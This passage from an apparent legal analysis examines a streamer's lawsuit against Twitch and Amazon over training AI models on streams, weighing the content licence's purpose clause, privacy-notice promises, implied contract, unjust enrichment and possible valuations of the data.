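In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, and it took comments until 30 October. The guidelines conclude that consent will "most probably" not be available as a legal basis for scraping, because a company that copies data from the open web has no direct relationship with the people concerned and usually can't ask them. Putting personal data on a public page does not amount to consent either. Companies can instead rely on a "legitimate interest" if people's own interests do not outweigh it, and the draft lists a chance to object before collection as one safeguard that can help. The guidelines do not govern Pandiscia's suit, which rests on American law, and they expressly exclude a company's use of data it already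 holds. Their reasoning about consent also applies poorly to Twitch, which has an account for every streamer and could have asked them all.

### Four people with different claims to have refused

A streamer who opted out on 12 August has the clearest position from that day on, because she learned of the training and refused it. If Amazon then trained a new generative model on her channel, it would have gone against Twitch's promise. Her refusal does not apply retroactively to 2024, but it is some evidence of what she would have said if Twitch had asked her then. Pandiscia is in much the same position, since he also turned the setting off after learning about it.

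A viewer's own setting does not cover what she types in someone else's chat. She cannot look for channels that have opted out, because Twitch has no plans to label them, so her only sure way to refuse is to stop chatting on other people's channels. Twitch could argue that she accepted its terms when she opened her account, but the channel owner's setting is not evidence that she agreed to anything. According to PC Gamer, Pandiscia's lawyers argue that the companies therefore never obtain consent from everyone in a conversation.

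A guest who speaks on another person's stream may not even have a Twitch account. PC Gamer wrote that the host's setting decides whether Amazon can use a guest's voice, but Twitch's published rule mentions only chat. The host's setting probably covers the guest's voice anyway, since the voice is part of the host's stream. According to BGR, when a viewer asked Minton what happens to people who have opted out but appear in someone else's broadcast, he called it "a good question" and had no answer. By joining the show, the guest agreed to let an audience hear them. That is much less than agreeing to have their voice used to train a speech model, and the host has no obvious authority to agree to that for them.

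A streamer who quit in 2025 never saw the setting while he was active. If he left his account open with old clips on it, Twitch turned the setting on for him in August 2026, and he had no reason to log in and notice. PPC Land reports that if he deleted his videos or closed the account, Twitch's rights in them end under its terms, with some exceptions, but that would not undo any training that had already happened. Nothing he did or failed to do about the setting can count as agreement to training in 2024 or 2025, so for those years Amazon would have to rely for permission on the terms he accepted while he was still streaming.

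## What Twitch's terms and privacy notice allowed

The express contract count depends on Twitch's terms of service, which contain the content licence, and its privacy notice. Pandiscia argues that training Amazon's models on streams went beyond the licence in force until 11 August 2026 and broke two promises in the privacy notice. Under California law, he must show that a contract existed, that he did what it required of him, that the defendants broke it, and that the breach harmed him.

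### Three versions of the content licence

Everyone who streams, posts or stores material on Twitch gives the company a licence to use it. Twitch's *Términos de servicio*, a Spanish-language page, preserves the 2021 licence in English. Users gave Twitch an "unrestricted, worldwide, irrevocable" right to use, copy, modify, distribute and create derivative works from their content without payment, and Twitch could pass that right on to others. The licence also covered any name, likeness and voice that came with the content. Streamers with a separate agreement signed by Twitch could have different terms.

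The 2021 licence had no purpose clause. Twitch later added one: "Twitch can exercise these rights in connection with monetizing the Twitch Services." PPC Land reports that this sentence was in force from 27 October 2023 to 11 August 2026. It may be somewhat older, because it appeared in the terms while they still banned streamers from simultaneously broadcasting on rival services, a ban Twitch dropped in October 2023. Finet dates the terms at issue from March 2024, which would fit if Twitch amended other parts that month. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, records the sentence in April 2026 in *Twitch may monetize User Content license* (2026).

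On 12 August 2026 Twitch replaced the sentence's last words and added a statement about storage.

| In force | Right to use content | Purpose clause | Statement about storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | "Unrestricted" | None | None |
| October 2023 (perhaps earlier) to 11 August 2026 | "Unrestricted" | "in connection with monetizing the Twitch Services" | None |
| From 12 August 2026 | "Unrestricted" | "in connection with Twitch and/or its affiliates' business" | Users direct Twitch to store their content and "every individual piece of it" |

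The complaint is the evidence for the August change to the licence, and it quotes both versions. ConductAtlas recorded a change to the privacy notice that same week but lists no change to the terms. Its record is probably incomplete, because Pandiscia's lawyers would gain little by misquoting a public document that Twitch can produce in full. Dated copies of both versions would show whether the licence changed in August.

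### Whether the purpose clause is a limit or an example

The 2021 licence was easily broad enough for AI training, because the rights to "use" and "reproduce" content cover copying a stream into a dataset and training on it. WpStream, writing before the August rewrite, argued that the right to "create derivative works from" a stream already covers a model trained on it. That point is disputed in copyright law, but Twitch would not need to win it. WpStream also relied on the phrase "now known or later developed", which is about media and formats, not purposes. Twitch did not close a bracket in that sentence, so it is hard to tell which rights the phrase applies to.

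WpStream did not discuss the purpose clause. If the clause is a limit, Twitch could use streams only in connection with monetizing its service. If it is an example, the right stayed unrestricted and the clause just confirmed that Twitch could make money from it.

California's Civil Code has rules for choosing between such readings. Courts look for what both parties intended when they made the contract, starting with the ordinary meaning of the words, and try to give every part of the contract some effect. Several of these rules favour Pandiscia:

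- An example adds little to a right that is already "unrestricted", whereas a limit gives the sentence a clear function.
- Specific wording qualifies general wording.
- However broad a contract's terms are, it covers only what the parties appear to have intended to agree on.

In the same paragraph, Twitch also used the words "including without limitation" to introduce promoting the service as an example of what its rights covered. It could have used those words in the purpose clause but did not.

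But Twitch licensed its own service to users for "personal use or internal business use only", and the purpose clause has no "only". The word "can" normally gives permission. The sentence is also plausibly an example, because it comes straight after the licence to use people's names, likenesses and voices. California's right-of-publicity statute forbids companies to use these for advertising or selling without consent, so Twitch had good reason to record that users agreed to commercial use. A strict limit would also have odd results, because Twitch shows streams that carry no advertising and reviews streams for rule-breaking, and neither earns money directly.

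Based on the wording alone, Twitch's reading is slightly better, but Pandiscia needs only a reasonable reading to survive a motion to dismiss. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Thomas Drayage* (1968), the California Supreme Court allowed parties to use outside evidence to prove any meaning the words could reasonably have. Twitch's internal drafts might show why it added the sentence, but they would carry limited weight because streamers never saw them and California courts look at what the parties expressed to each other, not their private intentions.

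Under section 1654 of the Civil Code, if the other rules leave a contract uncertain, the court interprets it most strongly against the party that caused the uncertainty. Twitch wrote the whole contract, and streamers could not negotiate it. Courts treat this rule as a last resort, but they may well need it here because Twitch and its millions of users never discussed what the sentence meant.

Pandiscia could also rely on federal copyright cases. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), the federal appeals court that covers California assumed that a copyright licence prohibits any use it does not authorise. A year earlier, in *Cohen v. Paramount*, the same court held that a licence to show a film on television did not extend to selling it on videocassette. But Twitch's licence is much broader than the one in *Cohen*. Relying on these cases would also help the defendants argue that Pandiscia is really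 bringing a copyright claim.

Even if the clause limits the licence, Pandiscia must also show that Twitch broke a promise, because going beyond a licence to use a work is normally copyright infringement rather than breach of contract. The appeals court drew this distinction in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), a dispute over software that played *World of Warcraft* automatically. Pandiscia must therefore persuade the judge that by writing "can exercise these rights in connection with monetizing", Twitch also promised not to exercise them for anything else. That is a reasonable inference, although Twitch never made the promise explicitly.

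### Which kinds of training would monetize Twitch

If the purpose clause limits how Twitch can use streams, whether the terms allowed the training depends on which model Amazon trained. The phrase "in connection with" is loose, and better captions could attract viewers who bring in subscription and advertising revenue, so Twitch could plausibly use streams to improve a speech-to-text model for its own site. Using the same model across the rest of Amazon would be harder to justify.

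Nova Reel is even harder to justify under the terms, because Amazon sold it to cloud customers who didn't need to use Twitch. An unreleased prototype would have earned nothing, although Amazon could say it was meant to improve Twitch.

The terms gave Twitch the exclusive right to monetize its service and mentioned selling and showing advertisements as examples. A streamer who read both passages would probably think of advertising and subscriptions, not the sale of training data. Amazon might argue that selling access to the archive is another way Twitch monetizes its service. This would be more convincing if Amazon had paid for the access, but nobody has reported a payment.

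### How the definition of "Twitch" helps and hurts Amazon

Under the 2021 terms, users contracted with Twitch Interactive, Inc., "collectively with its affiliates". Twitch did not define "affiliates", but the word normally includes a parent company. On that reading, users licensed their content to Amazon directly.

The definition was still in the terms after Twitch added the purpose clause, and a November 2025 copy of Twitch's *Cookie Notice* defines "Twitch" in the same way. The definition therefore probably remained in the terms until August 2026. Twitch may have dropped it then, since the new purpose clause refers to "Twitch and/or its affiliates' business", and the mention of affiliates would be unnecessary if "Twitch" already included Amazon. Or Twitch may have kept the definition, and its lawyers mentioned affiliates to leave no doubt.

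The definition could also help Amazon through the term "Twitch Services", which covers Twitch's websites and software and "any other products or services offered by Twitch". If Twitch includes Amazon, Nova Reel is literally one of the Twitch Services, and selling it monetizes them. A court is unlikely to accept this reading, because it would apply Twitch's rules to everything Amazon sells, from cloud computing to groceries, and no ordinary streamer would read them that way.

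Relying on the definition would also create a legal risk for Amazon. Twitch's terms describe a binding agreement between the user and "Twitch", so if that word includes Amazon, Pandiscia can sue Amazon for breaking the agreement. If it doesn't, holding Amazon liable would be harder, because a parent company is not responsible for a subsidiary's contracts merely because it owns the subsidiary. Amazon has a good answer, which is that Twitch had no authority to sign for it. But that answer becomes much weaker if Amazon claims the licence as its own, since courts can hold a company to a contract made in its name if it knowingly takes the benefits.

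Amazon's safer argument is that Twitch passed the licence on to it. The terms allowed this, and Amazon would not have to become a party to the contract. But Twitch could pass on only the rights it had, so any limit in the purpose clause would apply to Amazon too.

### What the August rewrite proves

According to The Next Web, Pandiscia's lawyers argue that the amendments "are themselves evidence" that the earlier terms did not give the companies the rights they used. Twitch can reply that the amendments only clarified the earlier terms.

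The change to the purpose clause gives Pandiscia some support. On the day it announced the opt-out setting, Twitch replaced a phrase about monetizing its own service with one that plainly covers Amazon's business. Twitch had little reason to do that if the old phrase was only an example. But careful lawyers also rewrite clauses that someone might misread, and Bussey's post twelve days earlier had already made a dispute likely.

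The storage statement is weaker evidence. By streaming, users now direct Twitch to store each video clip, audio segment, image and piece of text, and to use any automated tools enabled on the account to generate more content. Breaking streams into pieces would be useful for training, but the wording also resembles a US copyright statute that protects hosts from liability for material they store "at the direction of a user". Twitch may have wanted that protection for clips that its automatic tools create.

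The rules of evidence could prevent a jury from hearing about the rewrite. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, if someone takes a step after a harm that would have made it less likely, such as repairing a broken stair, the other side cannot use that step to prove fault. In *Pastor v. State Farm* (2007), the federal appeals court in Chicago applied the rule to an insurer that had reworded its policy. The court reasoned that companies would be slower to clarify confusing contracts if opponents could use each revision as evidence of what the old version meant.

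That decision does not bind a California court, and judges have disagreed about whether the rule applies to contract claims. Pandiscia could also argue that the rewrite was not a repair, because it gave Twitch more freedom to do what he objects to. Even if the rule applies, he could use the rewrite for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness. The rewrite is most likely to help him at the motion to dismiss, before the judge decides what a jury may hear.

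### Changing terms by posting them

Since at least 2021, Twitch's terms have allowed the company to change them by posting a new version, which users accept by continuing to use the service. Twitch promised residents of South Korea reasonable advance notice of important changes, and later promised European consumers notice too, but its terms included no such promise to most American users.

American courts do not let a company rely on such a clause alone. In *Douglas v. US District Court* (2007), a telephone company posted new terms on its website, including an arbitration clause, and a customer kept using the service for four years without knowing about them. The appeals court held that he had not agreed to the new terms. Customers do not have to keep checking a website for changes, and continued use can show agreement only after proper notice.

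Amazon lost on a similar point in *Jackson v. Amazon* (2023). Delivery drivers had accused it of spying on their private Facebook groups, and Amazon relied on terms it had introduced after they signed up. Amazon said it had emailed the drivers but could not show that the email gave them adequate notice, so the older terms applied.

Twitch's position looks weaker than Amazon's did. It allegedly emailed nobody, and its post on X announced a setting, not a new licence. A streamer who didn't know about the rewrite is probably still covered by the old terms, but one who read the new licence and kept broadcasting has probably accepted it for later streams. Pandiscia's lawyers quoted the new wording in August, so he would find it hard to claim he didn't know about it after that.

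However, giving notice does not let a company apply new terms retroactively. In *Cobb v. Ironwood Country Club* (2015), a California club added an arbitration clause to its bylaws after four members sued it, then tried to send their lawsuit to arbitration. The court refused because a power to change an agreement does not extend to claims that have already arisen. By the same reasoning, Twitch cannot use the August licence to authorise training that Amazon did in 2024.

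*Badie v. Bank of America* (1998) may limit even future changes to Twitch's terms. The bank had used its power to amend customers' account terms to impose a new system for resolving disputes. The court held that this power covered only the kinds of terms customers could have expected when they signed up. Twitch has a stronger case than the bank did, because its contract had always dealt with how it could use streams. The streamers' best reply is that supplying streams to the whole of Amazon's business is a different subject from running a streaming site.

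### What happens when a creator deletes a video

The licence is "irrevocable", but under the terms Twitch's rights in live streams and recorded videos end when the creator deletes them or, generally, closes the account. This rule should prevail over "irrevocable" because it is more specific. The rule does not mention chat messages or the text and images on a channel page, so Twitch may keep its rights in those.

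In 2021 the rule had three exceptions, and Twitch later added a fourth:

- Other people copied or stored parts of a video that the creator had shared on Twitch, for example by making a clip.
- Twitch used the video for promotion.
- Twitch needs a reasonable time to remove the video from backups and other systems.
- The law requires Twitch to keep it.

Pandiscia's lawyers point out that AI training is not on the list. Amazon could argue that the exception for copies applies, since its AI teams are "others" if Amazon is separate from Twitch. But the example of a clip suggests that Twitch had viewers in mind, and the argument fails if Amazon relies on the definition that makes it part of Twitch.

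The exception for backups and "other systems" may help creators. It gives Twitch a reasonable time to remove a deleted video, which implies that Twitch must then remove it, and a training dataset could be one of those systems. A finished model is different because Amazon would say that it no longer uses the video once training ends. Pandiscia's lawyers argue that a right to end the licence means little once a video is in the training data. They are right about that gap, but Twitch never promised to undo past uses. If the licence covered the training when it happened, deleting the video later would not make the training a breach.

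### The two promises in the privacy notice

Twitch also changed its privacy notice on 12 August. *Privacyverklaring Twitch.tv (Privacy Notice)* (2026) compares copies from 11 and 13 August. Under the older one, Twitch used personal information to run and develop features "found on the Twitch Services", recommend content, show advertising, prevent fraud and study trends among its users. Under the newer one, Twitch also uses it to improve technology, including AI, across "our products and services", and to develop generative AI models. The only other change corrected a typo.

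Both versions contain the promises Pandiscia relies on. Twitch promised to get the consent of the people affected before making its policies materially less protective of information it had already collected. It also promised to notify users, and give them a chance to decline, before sharing their information with third parties.

Pandiscia must first show that these promises are part of a contract. In *In re Facebook, Inc. Internet Tracking Litigation* (2020), the appeals court rejected a contract claim based on Facebook's data policy. Facebook had encouraged users in its terms to read its privacy policy but had not made it part of the agreement, and the court found that the data policy contained information rather than commitments. Twitch similarly tells users in its terms to "see our Privacy Notice for information". The terms have also contained a clause making them and Twitch's posted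 guidelines the entire agreement. Pandiscia can reply that Twitch's two statements are commitments by any ordinary reading, and that the notice is one of the "additional guidelines or rules" that the terms do include. The need to show that the notice is part of the contract is a serious obstacle to the privacy part of his count, but not to the part based on the content licence.

Twitch's promise about past information fits the events of August 2026 better than those of 2024. Twitch did not change its notice before the 2024 prototype, so if Amazon used streams then, the objection is that Twitch had not listed the use, not that it had weakened its policy. Amazon's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework, UK Extension, and Swiss-US Data Privacy Framework* contains a similar promise to Amazon's own customers, but that promise covers changes to "policies and practices". If the full text of Twitch's promise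 also covers practices, Pandiscia could apply it to the 2024 training.

His argument is stronger for August 2026, when Twitch added a use that was not on the old list and did not exclude recordings it already had. Twitch can say that streamers are better protected now because they can opt out, but that is true only if it was already free to train on their streams. Nothing in the old list clearly allowed Twitch to develop models for Amazon.

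US regulators have objected to this kind of change before. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission accused Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading programme, of applying a looser privacy policy to information it had collected under a stricter one. The company settled. In 2024 the commission's staff warned that quietly rewriting terms to use customers' data for AI could be unfair or deceptive. Neither action gives Pandiscia a right to sue for breach of contract, but both suggest his objection is conventional.

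**Videos as personal information.** Both promises cover only personal information, which very likely includes videos by Twitch's own description. Its *Additional State-Specific Privacy Disclosures* lists "video and audio recordings if you upload user-generated content" and the content of chat messages among the personal information Twitch collects. The version of 31 July 2024 has the same entries.

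Twitch could point out that California's privacy statute excludes information that people have lawfully made public, which describes most streams. But that exclusion determines what the statute covers, and the list Twitch wrote is better evidence of what Twitch meant by the words in its notice. Still, Twitch wrote the list to comply with state laws, so it can argue that the list does not define those words for every purpose.

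It is harder to say whether Amazon is a third party. Twitch's state disclosures support Pandiscia's view that it is, since they name Twitch Interactive, Inc. as the entity responsible for personal information under the notice and refer to Amazon as its parent company. Their example of sharing recordings is also narrow. It describes a service provider that needs the recordings to deliver a stream to viewers.

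The defendants' best evidence is in the privacy notice. ConductAtlas' *Twitch Privacy Notice* quotes a September 2026 copy, which allows Twitch to combine personal information with information about Amazon customers and allows both companies to use the result to "develop, and improve Amazon's and Twitch's products and services". Twitch changed only its list of uses in August, so this sentence must have been there earlier. Twitch had therefore told users that Amazon would receive some of their information and could develop products with it, which makes it difficult to treat Amazon like any other outside company.

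However, the sentence covers only combined information, such as a customer profile that links someone's Amazon purchases to the channels they watch. A folder of stream recordings fits that description poorly, unless Amazon matched the recordings to customer accounts. On balance, Amazon is probably not a third party under the notice, and the promise about past information is the stronger of the two.

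Residents of New Jersey may have a simpler complaint. In a June 2026 copy of its state disclosures, Twitch promised "affected customers" advance notice of material changes to the privacy notice, by email or through their account. The new opt-out setting did appear in people's accounts, but only on the day of the change. The promise is under a heading about New Jersey, so Pandiscia, who lives in Connecticut, probably cannot use it.

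### A stream from 2022

Suppose a streamer broadcasts in March 2022 and saves the recording as a highlight. She keeps using Twitch but never rereads its terms, hears about the opt-out setting in mid-September 2026, and deletes the video on 20 September. Her rights depend on whether and when Amazon used the video.

If Amazon trained on the video in 2022 and Twitch had not yet added the purpose clause, her contract claim is weak. The licence was "unrestricted", so she would have to argue that neither she nor Twitch had AI training in mind.

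If Amazon used her video for the 2024 prototype, the purpose clause probably applies, even though the video is older than the clause. The licence covers content that users "store" as well as content they post, and her video was still on the site. Twitch wrote the clause without an exception for older recordings. She would win on this point only if the clause limits the licence and the prototype had too little to do with monetizing Twitch.

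If Amazon used the streamer's 2022 recording on 1 September 2026, Twitch would rely on the new clause, which lets it use streams for Amazon's business, and argue that she accepted the clause by leaving her video on the site. She had no notice of the change, so under *Douglas* the old clause probably still applied to her. The result would be less certain if she had read the new terms in August and kept the video up. Her best argument would then be the promise about past information, because Twitch collected the recording in 2022 and never asked for her consent to the new use. That argument depends on the privacy notice being part of the contract.

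After 20 September, Twitch has no right to supply the video for new training, and it has a reasonable time to remove stored copies. A clip that a viewer made from the stream in 2023 stays licensed, and the chat messages from that night probably do too. Any model Amazon had already finished training would not change.

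## Implied contract and unjust enrichment

Pandiscia's claim for breach of implied contract depends on what Twitch and its creators did, and the unjust enrichment claim depends on what Twitch and Amazon gained. Neither claim is based on a written promise.

### How conduct can create a contract

An implied contract is a real agreement that people make through their actions. Someone who sits down in a barber's chair agrees to pay for the haircut, even if neither person mentions money. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 305. Implied-in-Fact Contract* (2025), a standard jury instruction, both sides must act intentionally, and each must know, or have reason to know, that the other will take the conduct as an agreement. The notes quote a 1977 ruling that an intent to promise is the "very heart" of such a contract.

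California's best-known implied-contract case involving creative work is *Desny v. Wilder* (1956). A writer described a film idea to director Billy Wilder's secretary and said he expected payment if Wilder used it. The California Supreme Court held that a jury could find an implied promise to pay, because a producer who accepts an idea on those terms and then uses it may have agreed to them.

According to Finet, Pandiscia bases his implied contract claim on creators' use of the platform and their participation in its revenue-sharing programme. He says Twitch promised in return not to copy their content at scale for undisclosed commercial purposes. Unlike Desny, he does not appear to have set any condition when he handed over his work. The conduct he cites is also weak evidence of a further promise, because streamers and Twitch would act the same way if they were only following the written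 terms. Streamers who never earned money on Twitch would have to rely on their use of the site alone.

### Twitch's bans on data mining and scraping

Pandiscia cites two of Twitch's rules to show what creators expected. One forbids data mining and "similar data gathering or extraction methods", and the other forbids access by robots, scrapers and other automated tools. According to PPC Land, he argues that creators reasonably understood these rules to prohibit bulk copying of anything on the platform.

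The wording of the terms does not support much of this argument. The 2021 terms list data mining among the things that Twitch's licence to users "does not permit you to" do, and scraping among the prohibited conduct that users agree to avoid. Neither ban restricts Twitch. Twitch also has to process streams automatically to run the site, for example when it moderates chat.

The bans may not bind Amazon. Twitch can give written permission for uses its licence would otherwise prohibit, and Amazon would hardly need to scrape the website, since its subsidiary controls the servers.

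It is also doubtful that creators took the data-mining ban as a promise from Twitch. Few people read terms of service, and a creator who did read the ban would have come next to the section giving Twitch an "unrestricted" right to use and reproduce their streams. It would be odd to infer a promise from the first section and ignore the second.

Pandiscia could find better support elsewhere in the 2021 terms, where Twitch said it used "reasonable security measures" to try to protect users' content against unauthorised copying. This statement is a more natural basis for the expectation he describes because it covers Twitch's own conduct and specifically concerns streamers' work. But in the same paragraph Twitch refused to guarantee that third parties would not copy the content, and users gave up any claims against Twitch if they did. Twitch might rely on that waiver if Amazon counts as a third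 party. Pandiscia would reply that the waiver covers copying Twitch failed to prevent, not copying it helped with.

### The written terms come first

Even if Twitch's conduct suggested a promise, the written contract may prevent streamers from suing over it. In *Lance Camper v. Republic Indemnity* (1996), a California appeals court held that a plaintiff cannot sue on an implied contract when a valid express contract between the same parties covers the same subject. Otherwise, people could use vague expectations to escape terms they had accepted.

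Twitch's terms deal directly with how it may use streams. Pandiscia could answer that they cover only broadcasting streams, not training models on them. His express-contract count makes that argument difficult, because it claims that the purpose clause ruled out training for Amazon's products, which would mean the written terms already address training.

The 2021 terms also include a clause making them the "entire agreement" on their subject. Only a document signed by both sides or a new version posted by Twitch could modify them. An entire-agreement clause mainly prevents people from relying on earlier or unwritten side promises. It is a serious obstacle for Pandiscia because the promise he describes would contradict the broad licence, and he does not appear to have a signed document.

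Federal rules let a plaintiff plead inconsistent claims, so he does not have to choose between the written and implied contracts yet. A jury also usually decides whether conduct created a contract. But a judge can compare the alleged promise with the written terms on a motion to dismiss, and this part of the lawsuit looks weak. The history of dealings between Twitch and its creators may help him more as outside evidence of what the purpose clause meant.

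### The covenant of good faith

Pandiscia combines the implied contract claim and the claim under the covenant of good faith and fair dealing in one count. An implied contract is a separate agreement, whereas the covenant is a duty the law adds to an existing contract. Twitch's written terms therefore weaken the implied contract claim but provide the contract that the covenant claim requires.

Pandiscia would not have to prove that Twitch was dishonest. Objectively unreasonable conduct can be enough, according to the notes to the Judicial Council of California's *Breach of Implied Covenant of Good Faith and Fair Dealing* (2025). The duty matters most when a contract gives one side discretion over something that affects the other. A 2019 ruling quoted in the notes suggests that this side may use its discretion for any purpose the parties could reasonably have contemplated when they made the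 contract.

That helps a streamer who joined about ten years ago, as Pandiscia did, when hardly anyone would have expected Twitch to supply recordings for a commercial video generator. It helps less if the relevant contract is the October 2023 version, because by then ChatGPT had been public for almost a year and AI companies' demand for training data was well known.

However, the covenant cannot add duties that conflict with the contract or forbid something the contract expressly permits. A California court applied this limit strictly in *Third Story Music v. Waits* (1995). Warner held the rights to some of Tom Waits's early recordings under a contract that let it refrain from marketing them. When Warner turned down a licensing opportunity because Waits objected, the company that would have shared the income sued. The court ruled for Warner because the contract gave it that choice and the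 company had received something of value in exchange.

Twitch can make the same argument about its "unrestricted" licence. If the purpose clause is only an example, the licence permits the training and the covenant cannot forbid it. If the clause is a strict limit, training outside it breaches the written contract, and a judge may disregard the covenant claim as a duplicate. The covenant could still matter if the clause lets Twitch decide which uses are connected with monetizing its service, because Twitch would then have to decide fairly.

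The covenant protects the benefits of a contract, so Pandiscia must also identify a benefit that Twitch took from him. Creators receive hosting, access to an audience and sometimes a share of revenue, and AI training does not directly reduce any of these. He would have to argue that limits on the use of his content were also a benefit of the contract, and that argument again depends on the purpose clause.

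### Unjust enrichment as a fallback

An unjust enrichment claim does not require an agreement, but the plaintiff must show that the defendant received a benefit and unjustly kept it at someone else's expense. Lawyers often call the claim "quasi-contract" because the law makes the defendant pay as if there had been a contract. For example, a customer who accidentally pays a bill twice can get the second payment back even if the shop never promised refunds.

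Pandiscia pleads this count in the alternative because a valid contract covering the dispute normally rules it out. The licence was "royalty-free", so if it allowed the training, creators had agreed that Twitch owed them nothing.

The unjust enrichment claim has more potential against Amazon than against Twitch, because Pandiscia clearly had a written contract with Twitch, but Amazon may not be a party to it. Amazon could invoke the contract to defeat the claim, but it would then risk being held to the contract itself.

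Amazon might also object that Pandiscia never gave it anything, since he uploaded his streams to Twitch. However, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 375. Restitution From Transferee Based on Quasi-Contract or Unjust Enrichment* (2025) covers someone who receives, from a third party, money that should belong to the plaintiff. The recipient may have to return it if it knew, or had reason to know, how the third party got it. The usual examples involve stolen money or excessive fees, so recordings streamers uploaded voluntarily are a less obvious fit. But Amazon owned Twitch and could easily have read its terms, so it would be hard for Amazon to claim it didn't know about any limits on the licence.

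### Whether California recognises the claim

California courts disagree about whether unjust enrichment is a separate claim or only a description of why a defendant should give something back. Mondaq's *California's Unjust Treatment of Unjust Enrichment* quotes a 2020 appeals ruling, *Hooked Media v. Apple*, in which the court said the state "does not recognize a cause of action for unjust enrichment". Other appeals courts have allowed the claim, including in *Professional Tax Appeal v. Kennedy-Wilson* (2018), where the court said the claim does not depend on what the parties intended.

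The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, addressed this disagreement in *Astiana v. Hain Celestial* (2015), in which a buyer sued over cosmetics labelled "natural". The court said that California has no standalone claim for unjust enrichment, but that a judge may treat a claim with that name as a quasi-contract claim for restitution. HackerNoon's *Plaintiffs in the OpenAI Lawsuit Don't Have a Claim for Unjust Enrichment* (2023) reproduces a defence brief that relies on the first part of this ruling. But the Ninth Circuit revived the buyer's claim and held that overlap with her other claims was no reason to dismiss it.

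Later that year, in *Hartford v. J.R. Marketing*, the California Supreme Court allowed an insurer to seek repayment of excessive legal fees on an unjust enrichment theory. In *Bruton v. Gerber* (2017), an unpublished decision, the Ninth Circuit read *Hartford* as allowing an independent claim for unjust enrichment. Pandiscia's count should therefore not fail just because it is labeled "unjust enrichment", especially as it is also labeled "quasi contract" and "restitution".

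The plaintiff could still lose the unjust enrichment claim early. In January 2026 a judge in the Northern District of California let web users pursue privacy claims against the data broker OpenX but told them to remove an unjust enrichment claim from their complaint, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenX Technologies Consumer Privacy Suit Survives Dismissal Bid* (2026).

Another obstacle exists only in federal court. Under *Sonner v. Premier Nutrition* (2020), a plaintiff seeking an equitable remedy, one based on fairness and awarded by the judge, must first show that ordinary damages would be inadequate. Pandiscia asks for damages as well as restitution and Amazon's profits, so the defendants can argue that damages would be enough. His best answer is that he could not collect damages from Amazon if no contract binds the company.

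### Amazon's gain and the streamer's loss

Amazon could have gained from the streams without costing any streamer money. Pandiscia still has his videos and his followers, and there is no public evidence that the training reduced anyone's subscriptions. Engadget quotes his allegation that streamers "lost money or property". The most plausible loss is a fee that Amazon might have paid for permission. But a streamer with 900 followers would have to show that someone would have bought a licence from him, or from a large group that included him.

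Unjust enrichment suits this situation better than a contract claim because it focuses on the defendant's gain. The leading federal decision is the Ninth Circuit's *In re Facebook, Inc. Internet Tracking Litigation* (2020), about Facebook's tracking of logged-out users on other websites. The court held that California law can entitle people to profits from unjust enrichment "even where an individual has not suffered a corresponding loss", as *Ninth Circuit Gives The Green Light to Novel Privacy Claims* reports. The court was deciding whether the users had enough at stake to sue, and they still had to prove that Facebook's profits were unjust.

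California also defines a benefit broadly enough to include a saved expense, so Amazon could have benefited from free training material even if it never released the 2024 prototype. The amount saved depends on what Amazon would have done otherwise. If it would have bought video, it saved the purchase price. But Amazon's VidLA paper used an existing public collection of YouTube videos, so Amazon could argue that other footage was available for free. A judge might not accept that comparison if YouTube's creators had not agreed to the use either.

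Not every free benefit is unjust. Twitch gives streamers free hosting, which for a small channel may cost more than the channel earns. In *Rodriguez v. Google* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California said that keeping a benefit is unjust only if the recipient acted wrongfully. The Judicial Council of California notes that the conduct need not be unlawful. For example, a company can act wrongfully by misleading people about how it will use their work, even if it breaks no law.

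There are at least two ways to measure what Amazon would owe:

- **The market price.** In the California Court of Appeal's *Maglica v. Maglica* (1998), a woman who had helped build her partner's flashlight company won $84 million after the judge told the jury it could consider how much the business had benefited. The appeals court overturned the award because the proper measure was the reasonable value of her work, not the company's growth. By analogy, Amazon would owe what comparable video costs, however successful its models became.
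- **The profits.** A court can order a conscious wrongdoer to hand over the net profit from its misconduct. This is one reason Pandiscia's lawyers stress Minton's 2024 remark, which they say shows that the companies knew such training had limits.

A plaintiff who seeks a defendant's profits needs a reasonable approximation of how much the violation caused, which is difficult to prove. In *Rodriguez*, a jury awarded $425.7 million to people whose data Google had collected after they turned off a tracking setting. The plaintiffs then asked for $2.36 billion of Google's profits. The judge refused because the damages were an adequate remedy and their estimate of the profits lacked sufficient support. Pandiscia would have to estimate how much of the income from a model such as Nova Reel came from Twitch recordings rather than from the model's other data, its engineering and Amazon's cloud business.

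### The Reddit comparison

Pandiscia's lawyers compare Twitch content with that of Reddit, a discussion site that sells AI companies access to its users' posts, but they do not put a price on Twitch content. According to The Next Web, they cite the $60 million a year Google pays Reddit and Reddit's AI licensing revenue of more than $200 million. PPC Land says the larger figure includes a comparable deal with OpenAI.

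The complaint's $200 million figure is a total, not an annual amount. As it prepared to go public in early 2024, Reddit disclosed data-licensing contracts worth $203 million in total over two to three years. It expected at least $66.4 million in revenue from them in 2024. The complaint may be referring to these contracts, but they predate Reddit's OpenAI deal, so its figure may instead be a running total of later revenue.

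The deals show that access to a large archive of people's posts can be worth tens of millions of dollars a year, but they are less helpful for deciding who should receive the money. Reddit licensed its users' posts under its own terms and did not have to share the fee with those users. If the Twitch case followed the same pattern, Amazon would pay Twitch, which it already owns, and the streamers would get nothing.

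If Amazon paid $60 million a year, divided equally among the creators who go live each month, each would receive about $8.70 a year if there were 6.9 million creators, or about $18.75 if there were 3.2 million.

This calculation does not value anyone's streams. Google paid Reddit for text and continuing access to new posts, and the price reflected what those were worth to Google. Equal shares would also give someone who streamed once as much as someone who streamed every day. The number of creators active in a month is also smaller than the number active over a year, let alone since 2024.

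Another comparison is Amazon's deal with the New York Times. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in July 2025 that Amazon would pay the newspaper $20 million to $25 million a year for material that includes news articles and recipes. The deal shows that Amazon will pay for content when it needs a publisher's agreement, but professionally edited text is not much like a Twitch archive either.

### What AI companies pay for video

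Prices for video suggest a far higher value. In January 2025 Bloomberg reported that AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, were paying creators $1 to $4 a minute for unused footage, or $60 to $240 an hour. Reuters published a similar estimate in 2024 from the head of a data marketplace, who put longer films at $100 to $300 an hour.

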